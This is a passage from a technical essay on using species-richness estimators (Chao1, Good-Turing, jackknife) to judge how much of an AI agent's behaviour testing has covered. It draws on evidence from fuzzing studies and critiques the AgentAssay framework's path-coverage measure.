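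Mao and Lindsay (2007), in *Estimating the number of classes*, proved results of this kind for species counts in general. Their argument depends on how many unseen species each observed one represents. If a path occurs λ times on average in 200 runs, the runs miss it with probability e^−λ. For every such path the tester sees, there are on average 1/(e^λ − 1) equally rare paths that the tester misses. That is 0.58 of a path for λ = 1 and about 10,000 paths for λ = 0.0001. One of the 18 singletons in the running example could be that rare, because a tester can't tell from a single occurrence whether the path was likely to appear. A change in the paths' probabilities that no tester could detect can therefore change the unseen count without limit.

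The result is slightly weaker for the number of species than for these odds, because in Mao and Lindsay's model the number observed gives a little information about the total. If a sample reveals 60 per cent of the species on average, a 95 per cent upper limit must still be infinite at least 47 per cent of the time. They quote I. J. Good, who thought that only a lower bound was usually possible because there might always be "a very large number of extremely rare species".

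Lower bounds are possible because undetected rare paths can only add to the total. Mao and Lindsay construct a whole series of them, of which Chao1 (without the factor (n − 1)/n) is the first. The second also uses f3 and f4. Written out in terms of the counts, it puts the unseen count at

(6 × f1² × f4 − 6 × f1 × f2 × f3 + 2 × f2³) / (12 × f2 × f4 − 9 × f3²),

which is 51 in the running example, for a total of 91 paths instead of 67. With exact expected counts, the series would rise all the way to the true number. With real counts, each step is less stable than the one before. If four paths had occurred four times instead of three, the second bound would drop from 91 to 79. If only two had, the denominator would be zero and the bound would not exist. This is unavoidable, since Mao and Lindsay also prove that estimators whose bias shrinks towards zero must have a variance that grows without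 limit.

An upper limit has to come from knowledge about the agent. Eren, Chao and colleagues, in *Estimating the Richness of a Population*, developed intervals with both a lower and an upper limit for archaeologists, who sometimes know in advance the largest number of classes that could exist. An agent tester also knows the maximum if the control logic permits only six paths, or if ten tools allow only 1,024 tool sets. *Nonparametric species richness estimation under convexity constraint* (2014) instead makes an assumption about the shape of the distribution. If the expected numbers of paths seen zero, one, two and more times form a convex curve, the drop from f0 to f1 is at least as large as the drop from f1 to f2. In the running example, that implies at least 30 unseen paths. The runs cannot confirm that the convex shape extends to f0, because f0 is unobserved.

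Chao1 is also a poor basis for ranking agents, because it estimates a lower bound that may fall short of the true number of paths by a different amount for each agent. An agent with a Chao1 of 67 does not necessarily have more paths than one with a Chao1 of 50. Chao and Colwell warn against such comparisons when the rare species differ widely in probability.

### Sixty-four paths

The size of Chao1's underestimate is easiest to see when the true number of paths is known. Suppose every run of an agent passes through six independent two-way branch points and takes the common branch at each one 90 per cent of the time. At one, an order lookup might succeed or time out, and at another, the agent might or might not ask the customer for a receipt. There are 2⁶ = 64 possible paths, and the probability of each depends only on how many rare branches it contains.

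| Rare branches in the path | Number of paths | Probability of each | Paths seen in 200 runs, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 53% | 1.0 |
| 1 | 6 | 5.9% | 6.0 |
| 2 | 15 | 0.66% | 11.0 |
| 3 | 20 | 0.073% | 2.7 |
| 4 | 15 | 0.0081% | 0.2 |
| 5 or 6 | 7 | 0.0009% or less | 0.01 |
| Total | 64 | | 20.9 |

The expected counts are 8.1 singletons and 3.7 doubletons, which give a Chao1 estimate of 29.8. The tester would therefore report path coverage of 70 per cent, when the true coverage is 33 per cent.

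About 95 per cent of the doubletons come from the 15 paths with two rare branches. The formula in effect gives the unseen paths about the same probability as the singletons, which it estimates at 0.46 per cent on average. The average unseen path has a probability of 0.093 per cent, a fifth of that, so there are about five times as many unseen paths as the formula estimates. An ordinary agent like this one has such rare paths because the probabilities of its independent choices multiply, and the products quickly become very small.

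More runs help, but slowly:

| Runs | Observed paths | Chao1 | Apparent path coverage | True path coverage | Chance that the next run is new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 20.9 | 29.8 | 70% | 33% | 4.0% |
| 2,000 | 39.7 | 47.5 | 84% | 62% | 0.45% |
| 20,000 | 55.0 | 59.2 | 93% | 86% | 0.03% |

After 2,000 runs, the tester has seen about ten more paths than the total Chao1 estimated after 200. By run 200 the tester has almost certainly seen all twelve branches, since the chance of missing a particular rare one is 0.9²⁰⁰, less than one in a billion. The unseen paths are all new combinations of those branches, so a tester who counted branches instead of whole paths would correctly report complete coverage.

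### Endless path sets

An agent that can loop without limit has infinitely many possible paths, so its true path coverage is zero after any number of runs. Chao1 still gives a finite estimate, and the apparent coverage can level off at a fairly high value.

The standard model for such a set is a power law. Let N(x) be the number of paths with a probability of at least x. When x is small, N(x) is approximately c × x^−α, with α between 0 and 1. If α is 0.5, about ten times as many paths have a probability of at least one in a million as have a probability of at least one in 10,000. Samuel Karlin worked out what samples from such distributions look like. *Notes on the occupancy problem with infinitely many boxes* (Gnedin, Hansen and Pitman, 2007) surveys and extends his results.

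For n runs, the number of times a path of probability x occurs is close to Poisson with an average of nx. The tester sees the path at least once with a probability of 1 − e^−nx, and exactly r times with a probability of (nx)^r e^−nx / r!. Under the power law, the density of paths at probability x is αc × x^(−α−1). Integrating over all x gives

E[observed] = ∫ (1 − e^−nx) αc x^(−α−1) dx = Γ(1 − α) × c × n^α

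E[f_r] = ∫ ((nx)^r e^−nx / r!) αc x^(−α−1) dx = (α Γ(r − α) / r!) × c × n^α.

Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. The only property needed is that Γ(2 − α) = (1 − α) × Γ(1 − α). Every count grows as n^α, so their ratios do not depend on n:

f1 / observed → α

f2 / observed → α(1 − α) / 2.

Chao's estimate of the unseen count is f1² / (2 × f2), which becomes α / (1 − α) times the observed number. Adding the observed number gives

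Chao1 → observed / (1 − α), so observed / Chao1 → 1 − α.

Gnedin and colleagues show that the actual counts, and not only their averages, approach these proportions as the number of runs grows.

With α = 0.5, a tester who sees 40 paths in 200 runs can expect about 20 singletons and 5 doubletons, which give a Chao1 estimate of 80. After 20,000 runs, the tester would have seen about 400 paths and the estimate would be about 800. Apparent coverage, the observed share of the Chao1 estimate, is 50 per cent in both cases. With α = 0.1 it settles near 90 per cent, so a tester with a target of 85 per cent would stop while infinitely many paths remained unseen.

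Nobody could tell from the counts in the running example whether the agent has 70 paths or infinitely many. The 18 singletons among 40 paths suggest an α of 0.45, and Ben-Hamou, Boucheron and Ohannessian (2017) confirm in *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* that this ratio converges on α when the power law holds. A power law with that α would produce about 5 doubletons, 2.6 paths seen three times and 1.6 seen four times. The tester found 6, 4 and 3, which are within ordinary chance variation. The power law also predicts an apparent coverage of 55 per cent, close to the 60 per cent that Chao1 gives.

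Some endless path sets lack a power-law tail. Suppose an agent keeps retrying a failed call, with a probability of one half of giving up after each attempt. Its paths have probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. In 200 runs it takes about 8 of them, with 1.4 singletons and 0.7 doubletons on average. These counts give a Chao1 of 9.4 and an apparent coverage of 85 per cent, which climbs towards 100 per cent with more testing. At the other extreme, where α is 1, almost every observed path is a singleton and apparent coverage falls towards zero, much as it does with full-text labels.

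A limit on the number of rounds makes the set of possible paths finite but may change little in practice. If an agent has ten billion possible sequences, 200 or even 20,000 runs are too few for the limit to affect the counts.

### The chance that the next run is new

The agent with a million extra paths has more than 10,000 times as many paths as the agent without them, but its next run is at most 0.1 percentage points more likely to take a new path. Because nearly impossible paths hardly affect the missing mass, a tester can estimate it even when the number of paths can't be estimated.

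Good and Turing's estimate of the chance that the next run takes a new path is f1/n. If one of the 200 runs is picked at random, its path is absent from the other 199 exactly when that path is a singleton, which is true for 18 of the 200 runs, or 9 per cent. The next run has nearly the same chance of taking a new path, because it is compared with 200 earlier runs instead of 199.

In terms of expected values, the argument is

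E[f1] / n = Σ p (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹.

The right-hand side is the average missing mass after n − 1 runs. The missing mass after n runs is slightly smaller, so the estimate is slightly too high on average. Ben-Hamou and colleagues show that this bias is always less than 1/n, which is half a percentage point for 200 runs. The argument holds even if the paths have very different probabilities or are infinite in number. Turing needed such a method for wartime codebreaking, where, according to Chao and Colwell, there were so many rare code elements that every sample missed some.

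In the running example, the missing mass is about 9 per cent and the sample coverage 91 per cent, while the estimated path coverage is 60 per cent. Both coverage figures can be right, since the 40 observed paths may be only 60 per cent of all the paths but account for 91 per cent of the agent's runs. A report that gives "91 per cent coverage" without specifying which kind will mislead most readers.

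In the 64-path example, the estimated missing mass is 8.1/200, or 4.0 per cent, which matches the true average. Chao1's estimate is 34 short of the true 64 paths, but the missing paths are so improbable, even together, that the estimated chance of a new path is still right. In the power-law example with α = 0.5, apparent path coverage stays at 50 per cent, while the missing mass falls from 10 per cent after 200 runs to 1 per cent after 20,000.

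For states, f1/t estimates the average number of new states the next run will visit after t runs. This number can exceed one, so it is not a probability. In the 200 runs where a single entry into a rare branch raised the number of singleton states from 18 to 28, the estimate is 28/200 = 0.14 new states. To estimate the chance that the next run visits any new state, the tester can divide the number of runs that contain at least one singleton state by t. The 10 singletons added by the rare branch all came from one run, so at most 19 runs contain a singleton, and the estimated chance is at most about 9.5 per cent.

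#### New in the sense of unlike anything seen

The same reasoning works without dividing runs into paths, so a tester who compares runs by similarity does not have to choose a clustering method. The tester can estimate the chance of something new as the share of runs that have no other run within the chosen similarity threshold. If 14 of 200 runs have no near neighbour, the next run has about a 7 per cent chance of being unlike all 200. *Concentration of the missing mass in metric spaces* (2022) analyses this estimator and extends the usual limit on its bias to this setting.

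Yi (2026), in *Good–Turing for neighborhoods*, estimates a related probability, that the next run will resemble some path that occurred exactly once, or exactly k times. With exact matching, the estimate for paths seen once is 2 × f2/n, which is 6 per cent in the running example. With similarity, the tester removes each run in turn and checks whether it resembles a path that occurs exactly once among the rest. One run may resemble several such paths, and an earlier analysis left open whether this overlap made the estimate less accurate in the worst case. Yi proves that the overlap increases the worst-case error by at most a constant factor, for any similarity rule that the tester fixes in advance. But the explicit guarantee is weak for small samples. For 200 runs and paths seen once, it allows a typical error of 34 percentage points.

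### How far the estimate may be off

A small bias does not make any single estimate accurate. The number of singletons varies by chance, and so does the missing mass itself, since it depends on which paths happened to occur. McAllester and Schapire, in *On the Convergence Rate of Good-Turing Estimators*, derived a confidence interval that holds with high probability, and McAllester and Ortiz proved further bounds that apply to any distribution. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), which uses the missing mass to study why language models invent facts, combines such bounds into one formula. With a confidence of 1 − δ, the true missing mass differs from f1/n by at most

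1/n + 2.42 × √(ln(4/δ) / n).

For 200 runs and 95 per cent confidence, the margin is 36 percentage points, so the tester in the running example can guarantee only that the missing mass is below 45 per cent. Reducing the margin to 5 points would take about 10,300 runs.

The margin is this wide because it has to hold for every possible agent and because the proof adds up several worst cases. Typical errors are much smaller. Acharya, Bao and colleagues calculated that, for large n, the mean squared error of f1/n is at most about 0.608/n, whatever the distribution. At 200 runs, that means a typical error of at most about 5.5 points. They also showed that no estimator can bring the worst case below about 0.570/n, or 5.3 points at 200 runs, so a better formula could reduce the worst-case error only slightly.

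The observed counts allow a sharper figure for a particular agent. Ben-Hamou and colleagues show that the variance of the error is (E[f1] + 2 × E[f2]) / n², in a model where the number of runs is itself a Poisson count with an average of n. Using the observed f1 and f2 gives (18 + 12)/40,000, and the square root is 2.7 percentage points. They also provide a guaranteed interval that uses the observed counts. For the running example, the three approaches compare as follows:

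| Approach | 95% range for the missing mass |
|---|---|
| Guarantee based on the number of runs alone | 0 to 45% |
| Guarantee based on the observed counts | 0 to 36% |
| Estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors | 3.6 to 14.4% |

The last range is the most useful for planning more tests, but it relies on an approximation that needs a reasonable number of singletons. A tester who must defend a safety claim should quote one of the guarantees or make more runs.

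The approximation is worst when f1 is close to zero. The agent that retries with a probability of one half has a 19 per cent chance of producing no singletons in 200 runs. The estimated missing mass is then zero, although infinitely many paths remain unseen. Ben-Hamou and colleagues explain that the estimate's relative error (its error as a share of the true missing mass) need not shrink with more runs for distributions like this one. They also explain that no other estimator can make the relative error shrink for every distribution.

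Good and Turing's method also estimates the probability of each individual path, but better methods exist for this. *Besting Good–Turing* (Han, Niles-Weed and colleagues, 2025) fits all the probabilities together instead of treating each count separately, and reports more accurate results on English text and US census data. But its analysis starts from a known list of possible outcomes, which an agent tester seldom has. For the total probability of all unseen paths, f1/n remains the natural choice.

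### A guarantee for paths above a chosen probability

A tester can choose a probability below which paths do not matter for their purpose, and so avoid estimating anything about rarer ones. If that threshold is 1 per cent, about 760 runs are enough to see every path at or above it, with 95 per cent confidence.

Probabilities add up to one, so at most 100 paths can each have a probability of 1 per cent or more. The chance that n runs miss a given one of these paths is at most 0.99ⁿ, so the chance that they miss at least one is at most 100 × 0.99ⁿ, which falls below 5 per cent at n = 757. For a single such path chosen in advance, 299 runs are enough.

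| Smallest probability covered | Most paths there can be | Runs needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 51 |
| 1% | 100 | 757 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | about 9,900 |
| 0.01% | 10,000 | about 122,000 |

Bhardwaj puts the cost of a complex agent run at 5 to 15 dollars, so the 1 per cent guarantee would cost roughly 3,800 to 11,400 dollars and the 0.1 per cent guarantee at least 49,500 dollars. The 200 runs in the running example give the same confidence only for paths with a probability of about 3.2 per cent or more.

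The tester needs slightly more runs for states, because each run visits several of them, so their probabilities can add up to more than one. If a run visits 20 different states on average, up to 2,000 states can have a probability of 1 per cent or more, and the tester needs about 1,055 runs.

This guarantee holds whatever the richness is, and the tester can calculate the number of runs before testing begins. It requires independent runs under fixed conditions, using requests drawn from those the agent will face. It does not limit the combined probability of the rarer paths. If an agent has 1,000 equally likely paths, each has a probability of 0.1 per cent, so a guarantee for paths of at least 1 per cent covers none of them. After 757 runs, the next run would still have a 47 per cent chance of taking a new path. A tester should therefore report the missing mass beside the threshold.

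### Rare paths and harmful paths

Neither the number of unseen paths nor their probability measures how much damage they could do. One unseen path may send every refund to the wrong account, even if a thousand others differ only in how often the agent repeats a search.

Suppose the agent with 64 paths handles up to three rare branches in a run but fails badly when four or more coincide. This is plausible, since developers seldom test what happens when a lookup times out, the order number is malformed and the customer changes their mind in the same conversation. The 22 dangerous paths have a combined probability of 0.127 per cent, so 200 runs have a 78 per cent chance of missing them all. At 10,000 requests a day, the agent would fail this way about 13 times a day. The missing mass of 4 per cent does not reveal the problem, because about 97 per cent of it belongs to harmless paths.

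A clean test record limits the probability of harm only loosely. If none of 200 runs overpays a customer, the tester can say with 95 per cent confidence that overpayments occur in less than 1.5 per cent of runs. At 10,000 requests a day, that still allows almost 150 overpayments a day. Böhme gives the example of a client who wants the chance that a fuzzer's next input exposes a vulnerability to be no more than one in 100 million. Without further assumptions, establishing this with 95 per cent confidence takes about 300 million inputs that expose no vulnerability. Google's fuzzing service, which runs 10 trillion inputs a day, would need about three seconds for this, but the same number of agent runs would cost at least 1.5 billion dollars.

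The argument behind f1/n also works for costs. If the tester assigns a cost to each path, the total cost of the singletons divided by n estimates what unseen paths will cost per run. If one of the 18 singletons in the running example overpaid a customer by 360 dollars and the others did no harm, the estimate is 1.80 dollars per run. Such estimates are almost exactly right on average, for the same reason as f1/n, but a single tester's estimate can be far off when a path is rare and very expensive. A path with a probability of one in a million that costs 10 million dollars adds 10 dollars to the average cost of a run. Of every 5,000 testers who each make 200 runs, about 4,999 will never see that path and will estimate its cost at zero. The remaining one will estimate it at 50,000 dollars per run.

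Random sampling is thus a poor way to find rare disasters. When the rare branches come from the agent's environment, a tester can find them in far fewer runs by triggering them deliberately. If all six choices in the 64-path example depend on outside events the tester controls, such as a time-out in a simulated payment service, 64 runs are enough to try every combination once. When the model itself makes the choice, the tester can't force it so easily and won't be able to produce some of the dangerous combinations.

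## How the estimators have performed on programs, language models and agents

Researchers can check an estimate of unseen paths only if they know how many paths there are or can keep testing until more of them appear. This is easier in fuzzing than in agent testing because a fuzzer can run for weeks at little cost, so most of the evidence comes from fuzzing.

### Chao1's first test on software

In 2018, Böhme tested Chao1 with American Fuzzy Lop (AFL), a fuzzer that creates new inputs by altering old ones, for example by flipping bits or deleting blocks of data. AFL keeps an altered input for further use if it reaches a new part of the program, or reaches a known part far more or far less often than before. Böhme extended AFL to record the path of each input it kept and count how many inputs followed that path. The count therefore left out any path for which AFL had kept no input.

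He ran this tool on six programs, with ten 100-hour campaigns for each. The programs ranged from a 44,000-line reader for JSON data to Wireshark, a network analyser with 3.5 million lines. For four of them, the average Chao1 estimate came within 10 per cent of the reference value in the first 12 hours. The estimates for OpenSSL, which encrypts internet connections, and libxml2, which reads XML files, took 48 hours to get that close. The standard deviation of the errors across the ten campaigns fell to 10 per cent or less within 12 hours, and to 1 per cent or less by the end.

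However, the reference value was each campaign's own Chao1 estimate at hour 100, so the average error and the spread had to reach zero at that point, whatever the true number of paths was. Böhme notes that this estimate may still be far below the true number. His figures therefore show how soon the estimate settles, but not whether it is accurate.

His data also allow a stricter test, comparing the total number of paths that Chao1 implied after six hours with the number found by hour 100. The implied total is the number of paths found after six hours divided by the estimated path coverage at that time.

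| Program | Found by hour 6 | Total implied by Chao1 at hour 6 | Found by hour 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| JSON reader | 2,612 | 2,646 | 2,665 |
| libjpeg-turbo | 2,224 | 2,336 | 2,623 |
| OpenSSL | 1,041 | 1,206 | 1,444 |
| libxml2 | 5,071 | 8,850 | 7,656 |
| ffmpeg | 2,420 | 3,370 | 2,568 |
| Wireshark | 427 | 436 | 456 |

In four programs, the fuzzer had found more paths by hour 100 than the six-hour estimate, although the JSON reader's margin is so small that it could be due to averaging over ten campaigns. Böhme continued the libxml2 campaigns to hour 800, and by then they had found an average of 10,846 paths, which was also more than estimated. Only the estimate for ffmpeg, a video library, was still higher than the number of paths found.

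The estimates were still somewhat useful for deciding when to stop. AFL's stopping rule would have ended the OpenSSL campaigns at hour 6, when Chao1's estimate of path coverage was 86 per cent, but the fuzzer went on to find 39 per cent more paths. The same rule would have continued fuzzing ffmpeg after hour 48, when estimated coverage was 99 per cent, but the fuzzer found almost no new paths in the remaining time. For the image library libjpeg-turbo, however, estimated coverage was 95 per cent at hour 6, and the fuzzer then found 18 per cent more paths.

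One libjpeg-turbo fuzzing campaign stayed at about 2,000 discovered paths until roughly hour 65, then jumped to about 2,500. Böhme says one cause of such jumps is a "magic number", a specific value that an input must contain before the program will process the rest. Until the fuzzer produces that value, the code behind the check contributes no singletons or doubletons, so the counts Chao1 uses contain no information about that code.

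Böhme also forecast how many paths each campaign would find in the next half hour to four hours, and could compare these forecasts with what actually happened. With U for the estimated unseen count and m for the number of additional runs, the formula is

new paths = U × (1 − (1 − f1/(n × U + f1))^m).

In the running example, where n is 200, U is 26.9 and f1 is 18, the formula predicts 7.6 new paths in the next 100 runs and 13.1 in the next 200. From hour 18 onwards, Böhme's forecasts were on average within 2 per cent of the total number of paths found. This accuracy was easy to achieve because the total was changing slowly. Between hours 48 and 100, libxml2 gained about 19 paths an hour, more than any other program, yet a forecast of no new paths over the next four hours would have missed its total by only about 1 per cent.

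The estimated chance of a new path (the missing mass, f1/n) was more consistent. The ten campaigns on the same program gave values of the same order of magnitude, while values for different programs differed by a factor of a thousand or more. Chao1 took longest to settle for libxml2 and OpenSSL, the two programs with the highest missing mass. So when the missing mass is high, the richness estimate may still rise a good deal.

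### False peaks

Böhme's 100-hour campaigns could not show where the number of paths would level off. In 2023, Liyanage and colleagues looked for that point in week-long campaigns with 11 fuzzers on 32 programs, which took 117 years of computing time in total. They counted branches, the alternative directions a program can take at a decision point. The number of branches covered always seems to level off when plotted against ordinary time. On a logarithmic scale, where each step multiplies the time by ten, it levelled off for only one program. For 22 programs the curve was a straight line throughout, so the fuzzers found about as many new branches between hours 10 and 100 as between hours 1 and 10.

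A short calculation shows how growth of this kind misleads the estimators. Let D(n) be the expected number of branches found after n inputs drawn at random. An input covers a given branch with probability p, so n inputs miss it with a probability of about e^−np, and D(n) is the sum of 1 − e^−np over all branches. Differentiating D once and twice gives the expected singletons and doubletons:

E[f1] = Σ np e^−np = n × D′(n)

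E[f2] = Σ ½ (np)² e^−np = −½ n² × D″(n).

A straight line on the logarithmic scale means that D(n) = a + b × ln n. The expected counts are then b singletons and b/2 doubletons, and Chao's formula estimates the unseen branches at

b² / (2 × b/2) = b.

The fuzzer finds another b branches whenever the number of inputs grows by a factor of e, or about 2.7. Chao1 and the first-order jackknife both add b to the number of branches found so far, so the fuzzer will reach their estimate after 2.7 times as many inputs, however long it has already been running. The second-order jackknife adds 2b − b/2, or 1.5b, which the fuzzer reaches after 4.5 times as many inputs.

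Liyanage and colleagues call such predictions "false peaks", because climbers who reach what looked like the summit find more mountain above it. They ran 30 week-long campaigns on each of six programs and counted basic blocks, stretches of code that contain no branching. They also calculated seven estimators at several points. A week is seven times as long as a day, so under logarithmic growth the fuzzer should pass all the one-day predictions of Chao2 and the two jackknifes by the end of the week. These are the averages:

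| Program | Found after a day | Chao2 after a day | First-order jackknife after a day | Second-order jackknife after a day | Found after a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ffmpeg | 15,296 | 17,237 | 15,362 | 15,428 | 22,555 |
| freetype2 | 6,294 | 6,836 | 6,439 | 6,551 | 7,204 |
| gif2png | 486 | 486 | 486 | 486 | 506 |
| jasper | 3,959 | 4,517 | 4,004 | 4,046 | 4,584 |
| jsoncpp | 1,113 | 1,113 | 1,113 | 1,113 | 1,124 |
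| readelf | 2,716 | 3,105 | 2,871 | 2,963 | 3,056 |

In all six programs, the fuzzer found more blocks than either jackknife estimator predicted. It also found more than Chao2 predicted in every program except readelf. After a day, all seven estimators implied that no blocks were missing in gif2png and jsoncpp, but the fuzzer then found 20 more in gif2png and 11 more in jsoncpp. The estimators' agreement was not good evidence that they were right, because they all depend on rare blocks and the data contained almost none.

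Some estimates were far too high or very unstable. After 15 minutes of testing jasper, an image program, Chao2 predicted 11,213 blocks, more than twice the 4,584 found in a week. After a week of testing ffmpeg, Chao2 predicted 31,047 blocks and its improved version predicted 75,424, although the two formulas differ only in a term that uses f3 and f4.

Analysing a program's code without running it did not give a reliable upper limit either. One analysis tool counted 8,850 reachable blocks in ffmpeg, fewer than half the number the fuzzer had already covered. For a small program called replace, it counted 228, although the fuzzer never covered more than 104. An upper limit calculated from an agent's control graph can also be too low if the graph omits something the agent does, such as a retry inside a software library.

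### Tests where the total was known

Liyanage and colleagues measured the error directly on five small programs of 173 to 570 lines. In each, the fuzzer stopped finding new blocks within a million inputs, and ten times as many inputs revealed no more. They took the number of blocks found as the true total and repeated each campaign more than 990 times.

All seven estimators underestimated the total at first. In two programs the fuzzer got stuck at an obstacle while the number of inputs grew ten- to a hundredfold, and the estimates stayed too low throughout. Shortly before coverage was complete, the estimates became too high. At that point, all the estimators except the improved Chao, which did worst, were within 15 per cent of the total on average, and they grew more accurate from there. The two jackknife estimators had the smallest average error and the smallest spread.

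Chao2 gives a lower bound for expected counts, but its estimate from a single campaign can be far above the true number of blocks. These overestimates probably occur because blocks often appear in groups. Suppose 20 blocks lie behind one rare condition and the fuzzer has already reached all the others many times. When one input meets the condition, f1 jumps to 20 while f2 stays at zero, and Chao2 adds about 190 unseen blocks. The first-order jackknife adds only 20. Once a second input meets the condition, all 20 blocks are doubletons and both estimates return to the number observed.

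Grouping cannot be the only reason the jackknife did well, because it also performed best in a simulation that ignored groups. For each of the six larger programs, Liyanage and colleagues treated the block frequencies observed after a week as the true probabilities, so the true total was the number of blocks found in that week. They then calculated how the estimators would perform if a fuzzer drew inputs from this fixed distribution, which also removed adaptive bias.

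Even so, the estimates said hardly anything useful about the total until the simulated campaign had run for about a tenth of its full length. After that, all seven came within 3 per cent. If complete coverage took 30 days, the jackknife would be accurate from about day 3, but a tester who does not know the total cannot tell on day 3 whether complete coverage will take 30 days or 3,000.

The simulation contained only blocks that the fuzzer had found within a week, so it left out the rarest ones and was easier than reality in that respect. Chao2 also sometimes came out much too high early on, for unexplained reasons. The Cauchy-Schwarz argument behind the formula rules this out for exact expected counts, so the excess probably came from rounding or sampling in the simulation.

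#### Generated programs and planted faults

Small programs can be fuzzed to completion but may be unlike large ones. In 2025, Liyanage and colleagues at the University of Sydney published a plan for testing 12 estimators on large programs whose number of reachable procedures is known. A generator would produce 100 random grammars, sets of rules that define which texts are valid, and turn each into a program that reads such texts. Each rule would become a procedure, so researchers could tell from the grammar which procedures an input can reach. The programs would average 100,000 lines and include some deliberately unreachable code, to detect any estimator that just counts everything as reachable.

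The plan calls for 100 campaigns of at least 24 hours on each program, or more than 27 years of computing time in total. Its hypothesis is that the true total will consistently lie within each estimator's 90 per cent confidence interval. Chao2 may fail this test even if it works as designed, because its interval describes the uncertainty of a lower bound. A second experiment would apply the sampling-unit check described earlier to 32 real programs with unknown totals, for example by changing the unit from 15 minutes to an hour. A later Sydney plan, by Attanayake and colleagues, concerns the difference between guided and random fuzzing. Both plans describe proposed experiments, so neither is evidence for or against the estimators.

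The idea of changing the sampling unit comes from an experiment in mutation analysis, which judges a test suite by planting small faults in a program. Each faulty version is called a mutant, and a test "kills" it by detecting the fault. Some mutants behave the same as the original program, so no test can kill them, and nobody knows in advance how many can be killed. Richness estimators are a way to estimate that number from the mutants that only a few tests kill.

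Kuznetsov, Gambi and colleagues tried this in 2024, using either single test methods or whole test classes (groups of related methods) as sampling units. According to Liyanage and colleagues, the estimates were unreliable because they depended on that choice. This is more worrying for agent testers than false peaks, because developers usually write such tests by hand, as they do many agent test suites. Hand-written tests are not random samples, and related tests tend to check related behaviour, so grouping them can change which mutants look rare.

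### Answers from language models

A language model's answers are easier to sample than an agent's runs, but researchers must decide which answers count as the same. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* deals with the number of distinct meanings among a model's answers to one question. A researcher can check an estimate of that number by asking the question thousands of times and treating the meanings that appear as a nearly complete list. *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* deals with the knowledge that a model holds but has not shown, and no such list exists for that knowledge. An estimate of this knowledge may accurately predict what a few more questions would reveal and still be far from the total.

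With only a few answers per question, changing one label can greatly change the Chao1 estimate. Suppose ten answers contain three meanings, which occur seven times, twice and once. The Chao1 estimate is 3.45 meanings. If the labeller decides that the two answers in the pair differ in meaning, the counts become seven, one, one and one, and the estimate rises to 6.7. Testers who run an agent ten times per task, as in the consistency experiments of Yagubyan and Mehta, would have the same problem when making estimates for a single task.

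### AgentAssay

The proposal to use Chao1 for agents comes from AgentAssay, a framework with an accompanying Python package that Bhardwaj published in March 2026. Its main purpose is to detect whether a change to an agent's prompt, model or tools has made the agent worse. It also calculates five coverage measures, each between 0 and 1:

| Measure | What it compares |
|---|---|
| Tool coverage | Tools the agent used, out of all its tools |
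| Path coverage | Paths observed, out of the estimated total |
| State coverage | States observed, on a curve that approaches 1 |
| Boundary coverage | Extreme parameter values tried, out of those listed |
| Model coverage | Language models tested, out of those the agent should support |

A path in AgentAssay is the sequence of actions in a run (reasoning, calling a tool or responding), each paired with the tool it used, if any. This is slightly finer than a list of tool names, because two runs that call the same tools in the same order follow different paths if one has an extra reasoning step. An agent that varies how often it reasons will therefore produce singletons unrelated to what it does to an order or an account.

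The total number of paths is the Chao1 estimate without the factor (n − 1)/n:

path coverage = observed / (observed + f1² / (2 × f2)).

For the running example this gives 40/67, or 60 per cent. Bhardwaj gives no version for f2 = 0, so the formula does not work for an agent that followed one path 45 times and five others once each. He also does not describe a confidence interval for the result.

States have a separate formula that does not use singletons or doubletons:

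state coverage = 1 − e^(−observed/λ),

where λ is the number of distinct states the tester expects for that type of agent. The result is a score on a curve and cannot be read as a share of the states. If λ is 25 and the agent has exactly 25 states, a tester who has seen them all gets a score of 63 per cent. If the agent has 1,000 states, a tester who has seen 75 gets 95 per cent. Bhardwaj acknowledges that choosing λ requires the kind of testing the measure is supposed to assess. Chao2 would avoid this problem by estimating the total from the states that occurred in one run and in two.

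AgentAssay combines the five measures into an overall score by multiplying them and taking the fifth root. This penalises a very low value on any measure, but the score can still rise when path coverage doesn't. In one of Bhardwaj's examples, an agent has tool coverage of 80 per cent, path coverage of 65, state coverage of 72, boundary coverage of 40 and model coverage of 50, which gives a score of 60 per cent. If the tester also tried the second of its two models and saw nothing new, the score would rise to 68.

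#### Does path coverage tend to 1?

Bhardwaj states a theorem that the Chao1 correction vanishes and path coverage tends to 1 as the number of distinct observed paths grows without limit. That number can grow without limit only if the agent has infinitely many possible paths. For such agents, the theorem fails in the important case where path probabilities follow a power law with exponent α, because the estimated coverage then tends to 1 − α, as calculated earlier for endless path sets.

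It is true that f1/n falls to zero with more runs, but the proof's conclusion that Chao1 therefore approaches the true number of paths does not follow. The ratio f1/n estimates the chance that the next run takes a new path, and that chance can become tiny while infinitely many paths remain unseen, as in the power-law example.

For a finite set of paths, coverage tends to 1 because every path eventually occurs many times and no singletons remain. Coverage also tends to 1 for some infinite sets, such as the paths of an agent that keeps retrying a failed call. That limit is correct but misleading, because infinitely many paths remain unseen after any number of runs.

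Under the theorem, path coverage can fall temporarily when a run follows a new path, but the falls are described in the proof as negligible once the tester has seen about 20 paths. In the running example, with 40 paths, one new path lowers coverage from 59.7 to 57.7 per cent. Coverage can fall further without a new path, a case missing from the proof. If the next run instead repeats a doubleton, f2 drops from 6 to 5 and coverage drops to 55.2 per cent. A tester who checks path coverage after every few runs should expect such falls and not treat them as changes in the agent.

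#### What the experiments measured

Bhardwaj tested AgentAssay in 7,605 trials, which cost 227 dollars in total. The trials covered five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and three kinds of task: online shopping, customer support and writing code. The first phase used 5,250 trials in seven configurations, one of which was for coverage analysis. That configuration had 50 trials for each of the fifteen combinations of model and task, or 750 in total, enough for one Chao1 estimate per combination. The published results include token counts, cost and response time for each model, but not path coverage, the values of f1 and f2, or a comparison with a known number of paths.

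The trials were also very short. Four of the five models averaged between 106 and 142 tokens per trial, about a paragraph of text. The most expensive model cost a third of a cent per trial, compared with Bhardwaj's figure of 5 to 15 dollars for a complex run. Runs this short probably have few paths, so a good coverage result would be weak evidence about long tasks. Bhardwaj lists agents with hundreds of steps among the cases he did not evaluate.

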